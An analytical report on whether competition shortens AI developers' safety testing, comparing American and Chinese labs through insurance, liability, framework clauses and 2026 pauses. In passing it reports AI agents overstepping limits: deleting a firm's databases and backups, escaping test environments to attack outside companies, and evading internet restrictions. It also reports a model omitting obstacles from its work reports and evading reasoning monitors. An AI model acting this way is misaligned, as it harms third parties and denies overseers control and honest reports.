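In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The business using the agent bore the loss, so similar businesses have a reason to pay for a more careful agent. But the agent had used an access token with too many permissions, so tighter security by the customer might also have prevented the loss.

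Courts can shift a loss onto the business that uses the AI. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, recounts how Air Canada was ordered to honour a discount its chatbot had invented. Without that order, the passenger would have paid for the error and the airline would have had less reason to want a better chatbot.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was not a customer of the AI product that it says harmed it. It is seeking more than $110 million from Google, alleging that an AI summary in search results described a nonexistent state lawsuit against it and cost it $25 million in sales in 2024. A person reading the summary had little reason to pay for greater accuracy about someone else's company. The outside companies that AI agents attacked after escaping developers' tests in 2026 were not customers in those tests either.

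When a model helps someone commit a crime, the customer wants the harm to happen. A safeguard that stops a fraudster loses the developer a sale, and honest customers get no direct benefit from it. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfake versions of their colleagues. Americans reported losing $893 million to fraud using AI last year, according to Infosecurity Magazine, citing the FBI. Market demand gives developers little reason to prevent such losses unless a scandal would drive other customers away.

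### What insurers and investors ask for

An insurer could solve part of the buyer's information problem by testing models and charging less to insure safer ones. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base policies for AI risks on simulated tests of how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit.

Many general insurers have instead been reducing their exposure. New standard wording, available in the United States since January 2026, lets them exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them. An exclusion that covers every model gives a business no discount for choosing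 a well-tested one, but it leaves the business with more of the loss, which should make it demand safer models. In Tsoy's model this is a rise in b, which increases safety training.

Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI. Their limits on AI claims are often low, and a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on such a claim.

Developers find it hard to buy enough insurance to cover their potential liabilities. Specialist insurers, who have an interest in stressing the danger, estimate these liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest companies. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base their prices, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*.

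A less concentrated market might be easier to insure, and premiums could then start to reward testing. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 related claims from a single provider's error. If businesses spread their use across more developers with different technology, one error would affect fewer of them at once. The benefit would be smaller if the developers used much the same methods.

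Investors appear to want some reassurance. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialist policies to the major developers partly to calm investors and regulators, since even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk. Investors who want this reassurance are asking for less than longer testing. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they have little financial reason to care how far the damage from a catastrophe exceeds the value of the company.

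### Sales after a safety failure

By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic still rose sharply in the third quarter, so any loss of customers was too small to stop their growth.

These totals are a poor test of whether customers punish failure, because a developer can lose cautious customers and still grow in a booming market. The attacks also caused no reported damage and did not show that the products were unsafe for paying customers. Three large developers made similar disclosures, so a worried customer had fewer obvious alternatives. A failure that hurt only one developer's customers would be a better test.

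Some purchasing decisions, such as Pinterest's use of open models, suggest that for routine work, customers care more about price than extra testing. Pinterest could still care about safety and make this choice, since a routine task may carry little risk and a company can add its own safeguards.

### The risks that customers will pay to reduce

The argument that competition rewards safety is strongest for frequent failures that hurt the paying customer, such as wrong answers, lost data and agents that exceed their instructions. Businesses notice these failures and can switch to another developer. The argument is weaker for harm to third parties, where it depends on courts or bad publicity to penalise the developer or its customer. It is weakest for criminal misuse and rare catastrophes, which are among the main reasons for testing frontier models before release.

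Customer demand could even draw effort away from those tests. A developer with a fixed number of evaluators may move them from testing for biological weapons risks to testing for coding errors, because that work wins contracts. Some of the work customers pay for also protects third parties, though. For example, an agent that reliably stays within its permissions is less likely to delete a customer's database or attack another company.

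Open weights weaken the financial link between customers and developers. A business that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers may value careful testing highly, but it usually pays the developer nothing. The developer can still earn money from safety if a good reputation helps it sell access to the model or support for it. That payment is less direct than for a closed American model, where every customer pays the developer or a company that resells its model.

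## How the leading American developers have tested and released

Customers pay little for tests against criminal misuse and catastrophe, so a developer under pressure from rivals would probably shorten those tests first. Several reports describe American developers doing so. But tests may also be short because the model is a small update or because the developer has automated work that evaluators once did by hand. Better evidence that competition shortened the tests would be staff saying that managers set a deadline with a rival in mind, a written policy that lets a company relax its safeguards because of what others do, or a release timed to a rival's launch.

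All of this evidence has to be interpreted carefully. Staff who talk to reporters are usually anonymous and may be unhappy with their employer. A policy records what a company is prepared to do, but doesn't show whether it has done it. Release dates are public, but it is easy to read too much into them. If three rivals each launch a model every two months, a date picked at random has about an even chance of falling within a week of one of their launches.

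### OpenAI's testing in 2024 and 2025

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the safety team had been working to a nine-day deadline and that executives wanted to launch before Google's conference. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

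Staff named a rival and the release date fits their account, so this is strong evidence that the date of Google's conference affected when OpenAI released. It is unknown how long OpenAI would have tested if Google had held the conference a month later.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but some testers of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition from Google, Meta, xAI and others. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

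This evidence is weaker than that on GPT-4o, because the sources blamed rivals in general rather than a particular launch. OpenAI's explanation is also plausible, since some tests that used to take people weeks can now run overnight on a computer. However, automation helps most with dangers that evaluators already know how to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work, and a week of testing would probably have missed them.

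### Late safety documents at Google and xAI

Developers usually release a new model with a model card or system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests it went through and their results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card three weeks later. Google had labelled this first version experimental, although anyone could use it. xAI (now SpaceXAI) missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety policy. It released Grok 4 on 9 July but did not publish the policy or a model card until 20 August.

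These delays are weak evidence about testing, because a company can publish late after testing carefully or on time after testing badly. Both companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI, so hurry is a plausible explanation, but no staff account or policy links either delay to pressure from a rival. xAI's case is somewhat more worrying than Google's, because for six weeks outsiders could not tell whether it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities.

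Both companies later published their safety documents more promptly. Google published a model card and a separate risk report with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI published a model card with Grok 4.1 the same month. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish such information, so publishing on time is no longer much evidence of what a developer would do voluntarily.

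The commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by late 2026 all the major American developers were testing models before release and bringing in outside testers. He values the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google publish, but suspects that xAI or Meta could easily game a legal requirement to produce them. He also doubts that the tests can stop a release, a more important question for this report than whether developers run them.

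### Policies that mention rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which safeguards a dangerous model needs, four days after the Financial Times article. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

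Anthropic already had a similar clause in a footnote to its October 2024 policy. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without adequate ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Google stated in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

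Tan's model relies on the same reasoning, that one firm's restraint achieves little if a rival will create the danger anyway. The clauses also support the crowding argument, because the least careful developer triggers them and a larger field is more likely to include a careless one. A single reckless release could allow several companies to relax at the same time. The clauses don't mention the size of the prize, though it may affect how readily a company invokes them.

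The clauses are good evidence that three developers expected competition to affect their safeguards, but not that any of them has cut a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company required stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra when it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

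Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a pledge to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that the company replaced the pledge with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest race on. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

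This is the clearest written evidence in any of the cases, because a senior executive cited rivals' speed as the reason for dropping a safety commitment. The condition about a lead resembles the Armstrong model, in which the front-runner can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. In a market where the lead often changes hands, a company with such a policy would rarely have to pause.

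Anthropic has done some of what it promised in place of its earlier pledge, and weakening that pledge did not necessarily shorten its testing. It planned to build an internal system by January 2027 that was at least as good as its paid outside testers at finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. In August the company published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its review process before internal use and the risks after release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

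The policy advocate Nathan Calvin is less impressed. According to thezvi, he complains, among other things, that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework that puts no binding limits on how it uses models internally. thezvi treats this second framework as the one written to satisfy the California law.

### Releases held back and training paused in 2026

Anthropic was holding back a finished model, Mythos, seven months before it and OpenAI began publicly calling for a slower pace. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and from April the company gave a preview version only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems.

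Most of the later slowdowns followed accidents during testing and training. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The table lists the main slowdowns and the reasons the companies gave. The account of GPT-6.1 Astra comes instead from The Wall Street Journal.

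| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | One kind of training for two weeks; its largest planned training run until 28 August | Hugging Face attack and the abilities of coming models |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and some riskier training, for several weeks | Breaches during tests |
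| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent got round limits on internet access |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Higher standards for security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Safety measures need time to keep up |

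Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the last of these.

In the spring and summer Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams temporarily stopped developing new features. In November Anthropic began moving more than 100 more employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects, as Mathur reported. OpenAI built a monitoring system that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Axios noted that, despite these measures, neither company was stopping.

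OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, weeks before its planned launch. Headlines typically attributed the decision to safety, as in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Dropping a finished model that late is an unusually costly form of caution. But OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only seven weeks after the news, and it was not clearly safer than the model customers already had.

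thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the safety document that OpenAI published with it. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model scored about the same on most tests of alignment, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also became easier to trick into giving harmful help, which OpenAI partly corrected. Outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the model, and OpenAI tightened access to its riskiest uses. So OpenAI did not skip the tests. It released the model after they had found problems, either because it trusted the added safeguards or because it did not want to wait longer.

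OpenAI was more restrictive with GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for security work. At first, only selected, approved customers could use it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Such staged releases cost less than a complete delay because the developer can earn some revenue and gather evidence while it continues to test.

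On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolated test environments and more spending on monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

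If the allegations are true, they show that a developer can save time in how it runs safety tests, which release dates do not reveal. OpenAI was testing its models for dangerous abilities, but the state objects that it did so in a flawed environment without enough supervision. The state blames a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development" first. That culture need not come from competition, since a monopolist may also want to grow fast.

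### Why the companies slowed down

Anthropic could afford to slow down. It still held $131 billion of the money it had raised, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi. But OpenAI also paused its training and gave up a planned release while making large losses, so spare money cannot fully explain the slowdowns.

It helped that both companies had recent models to sell. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A cancelled release threatens revenue this quarter, but a pause in training does not threaten it until next year.

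Incidents are the best explanation for the summer pauses. The pauses came within weeks of the attacks, and the companies gave the attacks as the reason. In terms of the four-week example, an attack on an outside company raises both the estimated chance of harm and the share of that harm the developer expects to bear through lawsuits, investigations and new laws.

Political pressure also affected the tests themselves. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the decision partly to political pressure, since OpenAI had promised outside assessments under the White House accord. The agreements must have taken longer than a day to negotiate, so the lawsuit itself cannot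 have prompted them.

Incidents do not explain every delay. Anthropic held back Mythos before any of the attacks became public. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the November delay, though he may still have had the summer's events in mind when he raised the company's standards.

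The evidence is weaker that each company slowed because its rivals did. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses overlapped, and the two joined in a public letter about pacing, but both had just had accidents and would probably have paused anyway. In the autumn Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The article is hostile to Amodei's proposals, but if its count is right, Anthropic delayed its training without waiting for Google to slow down.

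Anthropic's prospectus seems to suggest the opposite. thezvi reads it as a refusal to pace development unless the whole industry does. Yet Tech Trenches notes that the same document, filed on 26 October, disclosed a recent decision to delay pre-training by more than a month. The refusal and the delay are compatible if Anthropic will accept short delays alone but long ones only if others delay too. One would expect this of a company that fears losing its place, because a longer delay increases the risk of being overtaken.

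Some of the delays may also have slowed AI progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

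*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model that "advances the frontier" to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this measure, though less conspicuous than the previous one, would delay progress much more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the median estimates are a delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all office work, both with wide uncertainty.

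Amodei can still be right that six weeks is a substantial delay, because he and Lifland are measuring different things. Release dates matter more for competition between companies, and a delay can put a release well behind a rival's. The same delay can have little effect on when a dangerous ability first appears, which may matter more to the public.

Outsiders also cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The writer still believes that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement (8 percent according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times). A major index was adding the shares that day, which forced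 some funds to buy them, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, though they do not appear to have feared it much.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, its best model, for four months is better evidence of a willingness to give up an advantage for caution. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue by the third quarter, which suggests that the contest is less sensitive to timing than the developers fear. This is only one case, however, and Anthropic might have gained more with an earlier release. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's safety decisions set it back but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced those decisions.

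### Other reasons to hurry

Investors can create pressure even without a close rival. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Developers will have to earn a profit on that investment. When Mills wrote in September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and needed steadily better models to justify their valuations.

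Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by thezvi's count. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slow growth could leave the company short of cash, because its customers mostly pay for what they use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A monopolist with the same commitments would also need to sell quickly, but competition makes the problem worse because a developer that releases late may lose customers and the investors who would have covered the shortfall. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that safety might not keep up.

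The dates around Anthropic's listing fit this explanation. The company released two models ten days before its shares began trading and announced the pause in general releases eleven days after. But it had told investors about the training delay before the listing, when it had the most reason to look fast. One listing is too little evidence to show whether selling shares makes a developer hurry.

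The developers also openly cite rivalry with China as a motive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Amodei estimates the lead over China at six to twelve months, so losing six weeks of progress would shrink it by between an eighth and a quarter. If the delay sets progress back only a few days, as Lifland's figure implies, the lead would barely shrink.

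At least in the case of GPT-4o, domestic competition is a better explanation than fear of China for why OpenAI would want to launch a day before Google's conference. Waiting another week would have made no difference to an American lead over China.

The founders' beliefs may matter as much as money. Amodei's theory for Anthropic is that a company can make the whole industry safer by showing that good practices are possible, and that this works better if the company leads. He calls this the Race to the Top and acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry even with no interest in profit, because the leading company has more influence over how others build AI. Amodei adds that the approach works to some extent from behind, which weakens the case for hurrying.

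OpenAI's leaders have a different reason to release early. Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the future is safer if many people have access to the technology and can help society adapt to it, according to the Los Angeles Times. On that view, withholding a model carries safety risks too. An outsider cannot easily tell whether either belief is the reason for the haste or an excuse for it.

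Competition for recruits can also encourage caution. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but at least one rival has publicly copied a safety measure. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI then made the same promise. thezvi reports that neither has given evaluators as much access as employees, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

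### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how long OpenAI or Anthropic would have tested with fewer rivals or less to gain. All the American developers compete with one another, so none can serve as a comparison for the rest. But market structure evidently leaves managers a good deal of choice, because developers in the same national market have acted very differently. xAI released Grok 4 six weeks before publishing anything about its safety, and less than a year later Anthropic held back its best model for four months.

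OpenAI's history comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The company tested GPT-4 for six months when it had few serious rivals, and gave some testers of o3 less than a week when it had many. This fits the crowding argument, but it also fits the prize argument, because investors' expectations had grown enormously over the same two years. Automated testing had also improved, and o3 built on models that OpenAI already understood, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

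The cause of the 2026 slowdowns is just as hard to identify. The companies became more cautious while the potential rewards were still growing and their rivals were still releasing models, so competition did not prevent restraint. But the models had also become more dangerous, so the companies could have tested for longer than before and still for less time than they would have without rivals.

The published cases are also a biased sample. The public learns of cuts in testing when employees talk to reporters, and of restraint when a company announces it, so a company where neither happens would leave almost no record of its cuts or restraint.

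Better evidence would come from company records showing, for every model, when training ended, how much testing the safety team had planned at that point, how much it completed, and whether managers expected a rival's launch. If teams completed less of their planned testing when managers expected a rival's launch, even for models of similar capability, that would be much stronger evidence of competitive pressure than any anonymous account. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could collect this information if the companies let them.

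## How Chinese developers have tested and released

China could provide the comparison that the American record lacks. Chinese developers should test more than American ones if the prize argument is right, and less if the crowding argument is right. But Chinese developers publish little about their testing, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer skipped a test or did not publish the results.

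### Frequent releases, low prices and free weights

Chinese developers release models about as often as American ones, so release counts show no obvious difference in haste. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5 in February 2026 and three successors by August, a pace that Bloomberg called "iterating fast", according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Between June and November, Anthropic released at least four models: Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

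Some Chinese releases came at convenient moments. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that the model overtook Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard within a day. South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 shortly after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an American export control directive. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o had similar timing, but OpenAI staff explained the date. Without a similar explanation from Moonshot or Zhipu, the dates are weak evidence about testing.

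Chinese developers also compete hard on price. They were making radical cuts in June 2026 while American developers concentrated on premium models, according to TechInsights' *Invert the American Model* (2026). OpenAI soon cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). This complicates any comparison of the two markets, because competition in one changes the incentives in the other.

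The Chinese market is also less fragmented than its reputation suggests. ByteDance had 37.5 percent of sales of access to models in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). Those sales totalled only $184 million across all companies, though they had grown more than fivefold in a year.

With so little revenue available, many developers give their models away to win users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, programmers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, developers then try to earn money from support and integrating the models into customers' systems. Open release also helps developers that are short of chips. Scientific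 American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Other companies, however, could run the model on their own computers once they had the weights.

Releasing a model for free does not guarantee that many people will use it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that a month after release, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point. If attention goes mostly to a few models, a developer that tests for another month may lose users even though it loses hardly any sales. Releasing open weights therefore does not remove the contest between developers, unlike the full publication of research in Gan's model.

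Open release is not a fixed policy. Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed, as AI Under Heaven notes, and Xi's conference slogan about openness was not a promise that the best models would always be open. Beijing has so far tolerated the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*.

Some firms have stopped competing to build the most capable models. In early 2025 the start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models, and its competitor Baichuan turned to medicine. At least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models remained in June 2026, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report written from the standpoint of American national security.

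### The campaign against "involution"

Chinese officials use "involution" to describe ruinous competition in which firms work ever harder and none gains. In 2025 the government began a campaign to make firms in many industries, including AI, compete on quality instead of price, according to War on the Rocks. A revised competition law now bars platforms from forcing sellers to charge less than cost, and ProMarket reports that officials hope firms will spend the money they save on research. In February 2026 the market regulator summoned seven platforms, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's Douyin, and warned them about cut-throat competition, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein In Cutthroat Competition* (2026).

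These measures seem to have had little effect on AI model prices, since developers were still making large cuts four months later. The ban ProMarket describes applies to platforms that force other firms to lower their prices, so it would not stop a developer from giving away its own model.

Even if the campaign succeeds, developers might not test for longer. A developer with higher margins could better afford to delay a release, but it would also lose more profit for each week it waited. The campaign restrains price cuts but doesn't limit how fast firms develop, and officials want firms to compete through innovation. A firm that can no longer win customers with a lower price may try to win them with an earlier release.

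War on the Rocks argues that the home market has made Chinese AI firms willing to do whatever they must to survive. This broadly supports the crowding argument, although a struggling firm can also cut costs or look for customers abroad. In April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, so founders can no longer count on the reward of selling to a large American company.

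### What Chinese law makes developers test

Since August 2023, a developer that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public has usually had to assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups:

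- content that violates "socialist core values", including calls for subversion or terrorism
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as stealing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice

The developer has to write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It must then test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer. The last requirement stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything.

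The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a developer has met its legal duties, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades nine developers. A developer that fails to meet those duties can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and can be removed from app stores. A firm can also lose its compute vouchers under city rules, though those rules impose few duties of their own.

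This assessment barely covers catastrophic risk. A question about making a weapon might count as a violation of the rules on terrorism, but the test checks only whether the model's answer is acceptable. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities would, for example, give the model tools and many attempts to break into a network, or have biologists find out how much it could help them. The filing rules also exempt developers that do not serve the Chinese public, so they do not cover a model's internal use before release.

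The Future of Life Institute found that, as of June 2026, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly covered frontier risks. A draft standard in Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the possible dangers, but requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. Shenzhen requires an assessment of high-risk applications without specifying which risks. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in other cities. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, points out in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI safety but creates no new duties for developers.

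Chinese officials are paying more attention to these risks. In September 2025 they published a second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, partly in response to the arrival of AI agents, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. This version recommends regular tests for loss of control. A third version followed a year later. In February 2026 a state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that companies take part in CAICT's assessments by invitation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both China and the United States, the bodies that know most about testing often lack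 the power to act on the results.

Where Chinese rules do apply, they can disrupt companies' products. In July 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance took agent features in their Qwen and Doubao apps offline while they worked out how to comply with new rules on human-like AI, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). The rules bound both companies, as a common rule should, but they cover how AI interacts with users, not whether it could cause a catastrophe.

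The rules also seem to affect what developers work on. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but fairly uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Differences in training data may explain part of this gap, but it also fits with Moonshot having put most effort into the answers that Chinese regulators check.

### Voluntary promises and published tests

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance and CAICT. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, red-team their models, explain the models' limits and support research on frontier risks. The commitments resemble those that Zhipu and other developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier.

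According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part. The article also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

The most detailed Chinese framework comes from a state-backed laboratory rather than a company competing for customers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and AI that improves itself without control. Each danger has a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which a developer should suspend development or release. In the laboratory's own tests, some recent models crossed yellow lines but none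 crossed a red one. The framework shows that Chinese researchers know how to do these tests, but it does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The companies themselves publish much less. The Future of Life Institute looked for tests of dangerous capabilities in the documents that accompanied each developer's main model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reported tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. xAI reported tests for the weapons and cyberattacks only. The institute found no such tests for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Zhipu gave a score for finding software flaws, but to show what GLM-5 could do, not as part of a risk assessment.

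ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, though its known tasks are mostly collecting and cleaning data, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026).

In the clearest case of Chinese restraint, Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and restricted the model's most sensitive hacking functions to approved security partners. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously and publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Zhipu reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, so the delay gave maintainers time to fix them.

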